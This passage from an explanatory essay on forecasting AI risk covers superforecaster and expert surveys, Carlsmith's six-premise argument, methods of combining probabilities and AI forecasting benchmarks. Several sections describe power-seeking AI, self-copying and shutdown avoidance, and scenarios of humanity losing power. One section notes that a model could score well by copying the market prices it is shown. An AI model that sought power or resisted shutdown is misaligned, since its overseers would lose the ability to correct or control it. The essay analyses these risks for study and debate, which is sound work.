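These differences reflected two reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the arrival of humans on most continents, after which many large mammals died out. The concerned group was also more willing to trust an argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. This resembles the clash of standards that Millgram describes between philosophers and historians. More argument might not help, because a sceptic who distrusts long arguments has little reason to change her mind when someone presents a better one.

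One of the questions expected to reduce the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would discover before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

A larger effect would have been surprising, because a person's estimate today should already be the average of the estimates she might hold tomorrow. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate an informative crux with a person who puts catastrophe at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happens she will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't she will rise to 29.7%. The average is

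0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

She can't expect her view to move towards the sceptics' on average, though one possible answer would move it most of the way. In a summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute says that if a single question could be expected to close much of the gap, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly treat such a change as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable, but being influenced by peers in this way also means that opinions within each group are not independent.

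The study was small, and its organisers chose people because they held opposite views. It is therefore weak evidence about how far a generalist with no settled opinion would move after 80 hours of the same reading and argument. But its results make it unlikely that the experts and superforecasters disagreed in 2022 only because they were short of time.

### A virology test that AI passed years early

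In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute released *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on how much large language models might add to the risk of man-made epidemics. The median expert put the chance of a man-made epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% a year if AI models reached certain abilities. One of these abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most participants expected that to happen in 2030 or later, but subsequent testing indicated that a model had already done it by early 2025.

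The experts made this mistake despite knowing virology, because the date depended on how fast AI models were improving. The study is a good example of why Jackson and colleagues want people who know both subjects. It also shows one advantage of conditional forecasts. The experts had said in advance how the result would change their estimate of the yearly risk, so anyone who still agreed with them when it came out should have raised their own estimate about fivefold.

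Nobody has confirmed that the danger itself rose fivefold. The experts were wrong about when a model would pass a test, and they could also be wrong about what passing it implies.

### The panel that answers every month

The institute's largest current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. When it announced the panel in November 2025, it had recruited 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same surveys roughly once a month for three years, so the institute can track how each group's views change.

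The first results, published in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), needed a correction. The institute's summary had said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any software engineer. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* pointed out that panelists had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, pick each scenario as the best description of events.

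The two numbers can be very different. Suppose someone sees only a 10% chance of rapid progress. She thinks that 95% of the panel would recognise it if it came, and that 15% would claim to see it even if it didn't. She should predict that

0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15% = 23%

of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, although her own probability is less than half that. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute revised both the report and the announcement. The mistake was in the description, and the answers themselves may be perfectly good forecasts of the question people read. Still, an outsider who saw only the headline would have had no way to notice it, while one who looked up the wording could have found it without any knowledge of AI.

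The panel seems to be repeating the errors of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which covers the fourth survey, that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The eighth survey, held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, gives a clearer example. It asked how long a task the best AI model could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, using METR's measure. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. That passed the public's forecast and nearly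 reached the other two with more than seven months of the year left.

A generalist could have seen that these forecasts were cautious. The horizon would have to double every 216 days to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days between the start of the survey and the end of the year. That is slower than any of METR's three trends from January. Those trends were for tasks completed half the time, but if the 80% horizon grew at the same rates, it would reach 3.7, 5.8 or 10.9 hours by the end of December. As in the tournament, extending the trend seems likely to give a better forecast than asking a typical participant.

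Superforecasters' views on AI have moved closer to the experts'. In LEAP's surveys, people rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between the first survey in summer 2025 and the eighth, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap. Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than experts do. Their median date for an AI that can do eight-hour tasks 80% of the time is 2028, against the experts' 2030. Both groups see an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, superforecasters expect it in 2047 and experts in 2050. Superforecasters were more sceptical than experts about AI progress in 2022, but a generalist who assumed the same today would often be wrong.

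The ninth survey, on risk, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The tournament's AI experts gave the same kind of catastrophe a 12% chance without assuming rapid progress, which is higher than any figure here. The most likely reason for the difference is that LEAP recruited different experts, including many economists and policy specialists. A claim about what experts think can therefore change a good deal depending on which experts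 were asked.

Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts said 62% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. These forecasts will be easier to check than those of extinction, and if such an event happens, people will learn something about which causes they had underrated.

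The tenth survey, run from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects Americans' life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The panel associates rapid progress with both a higher chance of mass death and much longer lives, so its risk estimates can't just reflect a dislike of the technology.

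### How much the surprise about benchmarks should count

Superforecasters underestimated AI on the tournament's benchmarks by more than experts did, and it is tempting to conclude that the experts were also right about extinction. But faster progress would do less to the sceptics' estimates than one might think. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and put existential catastrophe at 0.12%. If catastrophe needs powerful AI, a sceptic with those two estimates who became certain that it would arrive should move only to

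0.12% / 0.9 = 0.13%.

An earlier arrival would matter more, because it would leave more time this century for something to go wrong. LEAP's median expert thinks a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Applying that factor to the sceptics' 0.12% gives 0.6%. This is only a rough guide, because the factor comes from a different group and a different definition of catastrophe, but the concerned group's 20% would still be more than 30 times as high.

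Most of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do and how people would respond, and test scores can't settle either question. A model that can pass the mathematics olympiad may still be easy to control, and a much weaker one could do serious damage in the wrong hands. The results so far give a generalist good reason to start from the measured trend when estimating when AI will gain a new ability, and to suspect that both experts and superforecasters will predict too late a date. They give her very little reason to prefer the experts' 3% estimate of the chance of extinction to the superforecasters' 0.38%, or vice versa.

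## How errors behave when separate judgements are combined

The method used to combine separate judgements into a figure such as 3% or 0.38% can change the result more than any single judgement does. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) is one of the best-known attempts to build an estimate of AI risk from its parts, and other people have since put their own numbers into its argument.

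### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. The systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. By instrumental convergence, such a system would have a reason to seek power if its objectives were faulty. The argument claims that by 2070:

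1. it will become possible and affordable to build such systems (machine learning, economics);
2. there will be strong incentives to build and use them (economics, military strategy);
3. it will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (machine learning, philosophy of goals);
4. some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (computer security, economics, law);
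5. this will continue until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (international politics, military strategy, security);
6. that loss will be an existential catastrophe (ethics).

The brackets give the fields that each premise seems to need most. Other divisions are possible. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for instance, has a separate claim about whether AI systems will know that they are AIs and know whether they are still in training.

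Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied:

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.051,

or about 5%. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, which is also the figure in Carlsmith's shorter version for the book *Essays on Longtermism*. He holds these numbers loosely. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

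Twelve reviewers also gave estimates, and their totals ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, where he worked, paid a group of superforecasters to make the same estimates. The table shows the superforecasters' medians beside the answers of three reviewers: the philosopher David Wallace, an anonymous reviewer and Daniel Kokotajlo.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters | Wallace | Anonymous | Kokotajlo |
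|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 77% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | none given | 70% | 98% |
| Premises multiplied | 5% | 0.2% | 2% | 2% | 44% |
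| Stated total | 5% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 65% |

Wallace and the anonymous reviewer agree on 2% for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will build such systems by 2070 but thinks they would probably do enormous damage. The reviewer expects the systems to arrive and expects people to learn from early accidents before the damage gets that large. A government persuaded by Wallace would mainly want to know when the technology was coming, while one persuaded by the reviewer would want to make sure companies reported their accidents.

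The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which multiply to 42% on their figures and 21% on his. But the last three multiply to 0.5% on theirs and 25% on his, so their lower overall estimate comes entirely from the premises about what happens after companies can build dangerous systems and are tempted to use them. Part of this disagreement is ethical, since the superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that a permanent loss of human power would count as an existential catastrophe, and a record of predicting elections is no reason to defer to them on an ethical question.

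### Why shared errors matter most

If the right probability for each of six premises is 0.8, the product of the probabilities is 0.8⁶, or 26%. Someone who estimates 0.9 for each gets 53%, and someone who estimates 0.7 gets 12%. An error of 0.1 is hard to notice in any one premise, but the highest of these products is more than four times the lowest.

The errors distort the result this much only because they are all in the same direction. If she says 0.9 for three premises and 0.7 for the other three, she gets 25%, which is almost right. A generalist should therefore worry less about the size of each error than about anything that could push all her answers in one direction, such as a gloomy temperament or a circle of friends who share her view. Carlsmith admits that the people he talks to most about AI risk mostly worry about it. Giving each premise to a different specialist should help,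 provided the specialists don't share a bias.

The multiplication also works only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Taken separately, each premise has a probability of 50%, and someone who multiplies those figures gets 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. The correct answer is

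0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 27%,

about 17 times as high. Each premise that turns out true is evidence that AI is hard to control, so the later premises become more likely, and someone who treats them separately misses this.

Conditioning can also lower a probability. An AI system that had just done $1 trillion of damage would have shown that such systems are dangerous, but it would also have frightened governments into acting. Whether humanity then loses power depends on which effect is greater. The probabilities apply only to the premises as originally worded. David Thorstad says in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that he has restated the six premises as unconditional claims. That suits his purpose of examining the reasoning, but a reader who attached the original percentages to his wording could not validly multiply them.

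### Long chains and vivid stories

Yudkowsky thinks that people who estimate a risk by multiplying the probabilities of many steps will nearly always get too low a figure, and he calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each stage, and so about a 2% chance overall. By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied that Trump had a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put the chance at 75%.

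Arbital lists several mistakes people make when they estimate an outcome's probability stage by stage. They forget to condition on the earlier stages, or they try to but change their minds less than they would if they saw those stages happen. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so anyone who wants a small total can get one by listing more stages.

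The charge is easy to make and can be unfair. Yudkowsky made it against Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. In a reply added to *The multiple stage fallacy*, Kaufman said his probabilities had been conditional all along, though he hadn't made this clear.

Carlsmith states his conditions explicitly, and he tested for the other problems. He calls his total a lower bound because AI could seize power by routes that don't fit his premises, such as a company releasing a dangerous system by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for these. He also reduced the argument to three premises, gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak test because, as he concedes, he was already used to thinking in six premises.

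Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, answered the three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. With only three premises, their number can't explain much of the difference between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. Soares thinks it far more likely that AI systems with faulty objectives would defeat humanity. Caution about the early premises can't explain the difference either. If someone today is certain that companies can build such systems and have strong incentives to, the six-premise total rises only from 5% to 10%.

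Long chains can also make a risk look too large if the steps lead to survival. Max Harms, who works at the same institute as Soares, imagines giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. The 1% yearly risk adds up to 63% over the century. He was criticising a blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, who had multiplied five steps to catastrophe and got 2.6%. A generalist can check her own estimates by working through both chains, since the probabilities of catastrophe and survival should add up to 100%.

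The blogger had already answered that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying at all. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high, although two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension and made it easier to imagine.

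A detailed account of how AI takes over could have the same effect on a reader who judges the whole story at once. Multiplying the probabilities of separate premises only partly protects against this, because a single premise can contain several events. For example, the premise that AI does $1 trillion of damage requires that a company uses the system, its tests miss the problem, and nobody manages to stop the system in time. Carlsmith made the same point in defence of his method in a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, where he replied that someone who doesn't divide a claim can lose sight of how many things it requires.

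Kokotajlo's answers show that the two fallacies are hard to tell apart from the outside. His total of 65% is well above the 44% his premises imply. He might have been counting other routes to catastrophe and correcting for the multiple-stage fallacy, which he had raised as one of his objections. A sceptic could equally say that he found the story too convincing. The numbers fit either account, so a reader would need to see his reasons.

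People can miscount the routes to an existential catastrophe as well as the steps along each one. AI Impacts has published a list of ten arguments that AI is an existential risk. If each described an independent route with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But AI Impacts warns that the arguments often don't involve independent scenarios or evidence. If all ten described the same route, the chance would still be 5%.

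*Probing the Improbable* (2008) explains a further weakness of very small combined estimates. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The overall probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

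Thorstad's total was the lowest among the twelve reviewers, at 0.00002%. He gave only a 0.1% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that nobody has established instrumental convergence in a form strong enough to support the argument. He may be right, but a reader who thinks there is a 1% chance that he is mistaken, and who would accept 5% if he were, should estimate about 0.05%, more than 2,000 times his figure. Allowing for error changes a high estimate much less, proportionally. A 10% chance of a flaw in the case for 99% would lower that estimate only to about 90%.

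### When a group accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion

So far one person has judged every premise. When several people do, the group can contradict itself even if each member is consistent. Suppose three advisers agree that AI will cause a catastrophe only if safe systems are much harder to build and governments also fail to respond in time.

| Adviser | Safe systems much harder? | Governments fail? | Catastrophe? |
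|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bo | Yes | No | No |
| Cy | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it earlier in courts with several judges. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure will always produce consistent group judgements if it accepts any consistent opinions from members, treats all members alike and all propositions alike.

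Averaging a panel's probabilities for each premise and then multiplying the averages can also give a total well above what any member believes. If Wallace and the anonymous reviewer did this, using the reviewer's 70% for the last premise, they would get a risk of about 5%, though neither believes it is much above 2%. A generalist reading a panel's total should therefore check whether the panel combined its members' answers to each premise or their answers to the whole question.

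A group can vote on the conclusion, or it can vote on the premises and accept whatever follows. List also described a version in which different members judge different premises. Suppose nine people, whose errors are independent, have to decide whether a catastrophe will happen, and three premises must all be true for it to happen. As generalists, each is right about any premise 60% of the time. If they divide into three groups of three and each group studies one premise, each person is right about their group's premise 80% of the time.

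| Procedure | Group sees the danger when all three premises are true | Group raises a false alarm when one premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| Nine generalists vote on the conclusion | 3% | 0.5% |
| Nine generalists vote on each premise | 39% | 14% |
| Three specialists vote on each premise | 72% | 8% |

Voting on the conclusion almost always misses a real danger, because a member who is wrong about any one premise will usually vote no. Voting on the premises catches far more real dangers but raises more false alarms. The group does better on both counts with specialists than with generalists, and in this example that holds as long as the specialists are right more than about 66% of the time.

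Specialists help less in a large group. With 301 generalists who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about each premise more than 99.9% of the time, so studying the premises would add almost nothing. But if the premises are so technical that generalists are right only 40% of the time, adding more generalists makes the majority less likely to be right. In a group of nine, the majority would be right about a premise only 27% of the time.

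These results depend on independent errors. If the three specialists on each premise trained in the same laboratory and make the same mistakes, their votes count as one, and the group recognises a real danger only 51% of the time. The procedure is also poorly suited to Carlsmith's premises, which can't be judged separately. A diplomat estimating whether humanity would lose power has to assume that AI has already done $1 trillion of damage, and she needs the machine-learning researcher to tell her what that damage would imply about the systems.

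### Averaging people who are far apart

A generalist who ignores the premises and only combines people's totals still has to choose a rule. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, the sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The plain average is about 10%. Many forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the two odds and taking the square root:

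√(0.0012/0.9988 × 0.2/0.8) = 0.017,

a probability of about 1.7%. A safety measure worth its cost at any probability above 5% would pass under one rule and fail under the other, with no change in anybody's opinion.

The plain average barely changes when the sceptics become more confident. If they cut their estimate a thousandfold, to 0.00012%, the average would stay at 10%, while the geometric mean would fall to about 0.05%. With the geometric mean, one extremely confident person can therefore outweigh everyone else, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero.

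One mathematical advantage of the geometric rule is that it gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after their answers are combined. Suppose both groups learn of evidence that is five times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If they update first, their probabilities become 0.6% and 56%, which average 28%. Averaging first and then updating gives 36%. The geometric mean of odds gives 8% in either order.

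But the plain average is easier to interpret for someone who has to make a decision. If she thinks one of the two groups is right and has no idea which, her probability should be the average, about 10%. The geometric mean makes more sense if she thinks both groups are making noisy estimates of the same thing and the truth lies between them. Because the two groups started from different pictures of how the world changes, it seems more likely that one picture is roughly right than that the truth is in the middle. That favours the plain average, though not necessarily with equal weights.

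### Which premises people disagree about

In *Why They Disagree* (first released in December 2025, revised in September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the premises that divide optimists and pessimists about AI. They used transcripts from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with many guests from technology. Two AI models independently broke each guest's statements about AI into conclusions and premises, and a third compared the results and produced the final version.

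The models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, excluding pairs from the same speaker, and found that 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs were contradictory. The models then looked for root disagreements, which wouldn't disappear if the speakers settled some other point.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
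|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 29% | 40% |
| Forecast: what will happen | 11% | 26% |
| Factual: what is true now | 39% | 19% |
| Evaluative: what is good or bad | 17% | 11% |

The small remainder concerned definitions. The guests talked mostly about facts but disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both think extinction is unacceptable. Their root disagreements include whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could make it possible to recover from other systems' failures.

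Guests often leave their values unstated, so the models may have missed some disagreements about values. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in unstated premises, which 76% of the conclusions needed, so part of the data is guesswork. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196. The number of pairs makes the study look bigger than it is, since a single unusual conclusion can appear in about a hundred of them. The researchers allowed for this in their error ranges, and the large share of causes and forecasts held up. But one interviewer chose the guests, and most of them never argued with each other. The study covers opinions about the risk itself, and two people who agree that the risk is 5% may still disagree about whether that justifies stopping.

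The superforecasters' answers to the six premises fit this pattern fairly well. Their probability that trillion-dollar damage would lead to humanity losing power was eight times lower than Carlsmith's, and their probability for the ethical premise was 2.4 times lower. If they accepted his ethics, the product of their six estimates would rise only from 0.2% to 0.5%. Evidence about how well governments and companies contain the first serious accidents could change it much more.

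## Whether AI systems can supply the missing expertise

A generalist who wants to judge that evidence for herself can now have an AI system explain a virology paper, check her arithmetic and summarise the history of arms control in a single evening. If its answers were as good as a specialist's in every field, the limit Jones describes on what one person can learn would matter much less. She wouldn't have to choose between experts or find the few people who understand both biology and AI. How close AI comes to that standard depends on the task, and researchers have tested it most thoroughly on forecasting.

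### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which continually compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. A program generates half of the questions from databases, such as whether a share price will rise by a certain date. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and include some about one-off political events.

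In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, built by the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, there would be a 41% chance of a gap like the one observed. For the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16%. These figures don't prove equality, because a somewhat worse system could easily produce them too. The institute says that the error ranges overlap a lot and that the results suggest parity more than an AI lead.

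ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, and comparing them relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores stay fixed. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although the research that made them famous found that teamwork and updating help. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, they had little time to answer many questions, and about eight people forecast each one, while the company normally uses at least 16.

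Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to defend them, but the institute doesn't dispute the age of the human data. The obvious remedy is to give people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says the company has invited the leading AI developers to such a contest and received no response. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early October.

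### What the market price contributes

On questions taken from markets, forecasters can see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. A model could get a respectable score by copying those prices instead of forecasting.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much the price is worth. To compare people who answered different questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on each question. The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 on 57 market questions, and the market averaged 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. ForecastBench then adds the market's average score on all its market questions, 0.0769, and converts the result to an index on which higher is better:

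(1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) × 100 = 75.6.

The table shows how other forecasters compared in August 2026. The institute runs the baseline models itself, without the extra tools that competitors add.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| Baseline models without the market price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the market price | 68.1 |
| Repeats the price it was shown | 70.9 |
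| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 sets of forecasts that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after he allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. He argues that he can fairly test these two separately because others had named them before his analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters. But the institute named Cassi's system because it had scored well, so testing it again on many of the same questions doesn't rule out luck.

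For AI risk, the most worrying result is that the baseline models did barely better than a coin toss when they weren't given a market price. Systems that can search the news should do better. But a generalist asking about human extinction can't give the system a trustworthy market price, because nobody could collect on a correct bet that it will happen.

### The Metaculus Cup

Contests with live human opponents avoid some of these problems. AI improved quickly in them, but from a low base. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on questions from 2024 and found that the best still did significantly worse than a group of experts. Metaculus (2026) said in February that people were still ahead, but projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

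Every season, people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions in the Metaculus Cup. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026, and a system from the startup Preseen came third. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, forecasters on Metaculus gave an AI system a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. An AI system won on 5 September, and others came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

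One cup is weak evidence of who forecasts better, since luck matters a great deal over fifty questions. Lu cites a calculation in which a forecaster who knows the true probabilities competes with one whose forecasts contain a lot of random error. Over fifty questions, the worse forecaster still wins 24% of the time. The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions look at most four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. But it also says that AI forecasters are now close to human performance, which its author had denied a year earlier.

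In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They think much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, and that good forecasters are already near the limit of accuracy. They expect parity, so a narrow AI win over individuals wouldn't refute them, but a lasting lead over teams of superforecasters would. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the answer should be clear within two years.

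According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, forecasts are probably not equally close to the limit of accuracy on every question. The post suggests that someone with a deep enough understanding of economics could work out whether cheap AI labour would replace human work or complement it. If that is right, an AI system could greatly improve on human judgement about the effects of AI, though a four-month contest might never reveal it.

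AI forecasts would be useful to a generalist even if they were only as accurate as those of human superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the startup FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price and speed, a generalist could ask about every premise in an argument, then change the wording and ask again.

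### Alexander's treaty question

Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds and similar infections by 2040. It gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources, taking five minutes and costing $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The answers were consistent, but nobody will know for years whether they were right.

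Alexander then asked for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander belongs to a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into getting such a treaty. He decided that the question was too unlike the ones on which these systems had proved accurate, and added that AI experts had predicted AI better than superforecasters in the past. He admits that this looks bad, because he had just complained that other people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters, and he rejected their answer the first time it seriously challenged his own view.

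His first reason is a good one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes several kinds of question on which the systems are weak or untested, and AI risk involves all of them:

- On conditional questions, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them, about a year before the post.
- Causal questions ask what a policy would change. A party might win an election because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after its victory wouldn't show that voting for it did any harm. The institute is testing systems on a computer strategy game, where researchers can change one decision and replay the rest.
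- Long-range questions take decades to check, and capable AI forecasters haven't existed that long.
- Questions about AI progress have misled people and machines alike. In summer 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, that year. Alexander counts this among their failures.

Experts at the institute told Alexander that instructing a system to assume fast AI progress doesn't correct the last weakness, because the system then raises all its estimates about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

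His second reason is less convincing here. The experts' advantage was in predicting what AI would be able to do. A treaty depends mostly on what two governments will agree to, and the systems have a better record on politics. Faster AI progress than the systems expect could frighten the governments into an agreement or make each more determined to win. So Alexander has reason to be less certain of 1% or 2.2%, but not to assume the true figure is much higher. The two systems' similar estimates add little evidence, since both companies build on similar models that draw on much of the same news.

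Anyone can reject an unwelcome forecast from an AI system by saying that the question was unusual. A generalist can guard against doing this by writing down, before she asks, which kinds of question she would trust the system to answer.

### Simulated experts

People who divide AI risk into parts can also use AI models in place of missing specialists. Jackson and colleagues list these simulated experts as an option alongside domain experts and forecasters. Murray and colleagues needed thousands of estimates for their models of cyberattacks, far more than nine volunteers could supply. They wrote descriptions of five imaginary security experts with different skills and gave each to a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made estimates in that role. One human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

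Murray and colleagues also tried combining the five sets of answers and running a second round, as in a Delphi study. This made no significant difference to the quality of the estimates, so they kept to one round. Human experts can learn from each other between rounds, but five copies of one model have the same knowledge and are likely to make the same mistakes, even when they are given different job titles.

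*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes four checks on risk estimates made by an AI model. Researchers tested whether the model could predict, from a description of a hacking problem, how long people had taken to solve it. They checked whether its estimates of how much AI would help attackers were higher for AI that could solve harder problems. They also checked whether the estimates moved in the right direction when the imaginary attackers were more skilled or the defenders better prepared, and compared the overall pattern with human experts' answers.

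Most of these checks test consistency, which is worth doing because even the human experts were sometimes inconsistent. But a model could pass the consistency tests and still estimate every probability ten times too high. Only the first check compares the model's answers with measurements.

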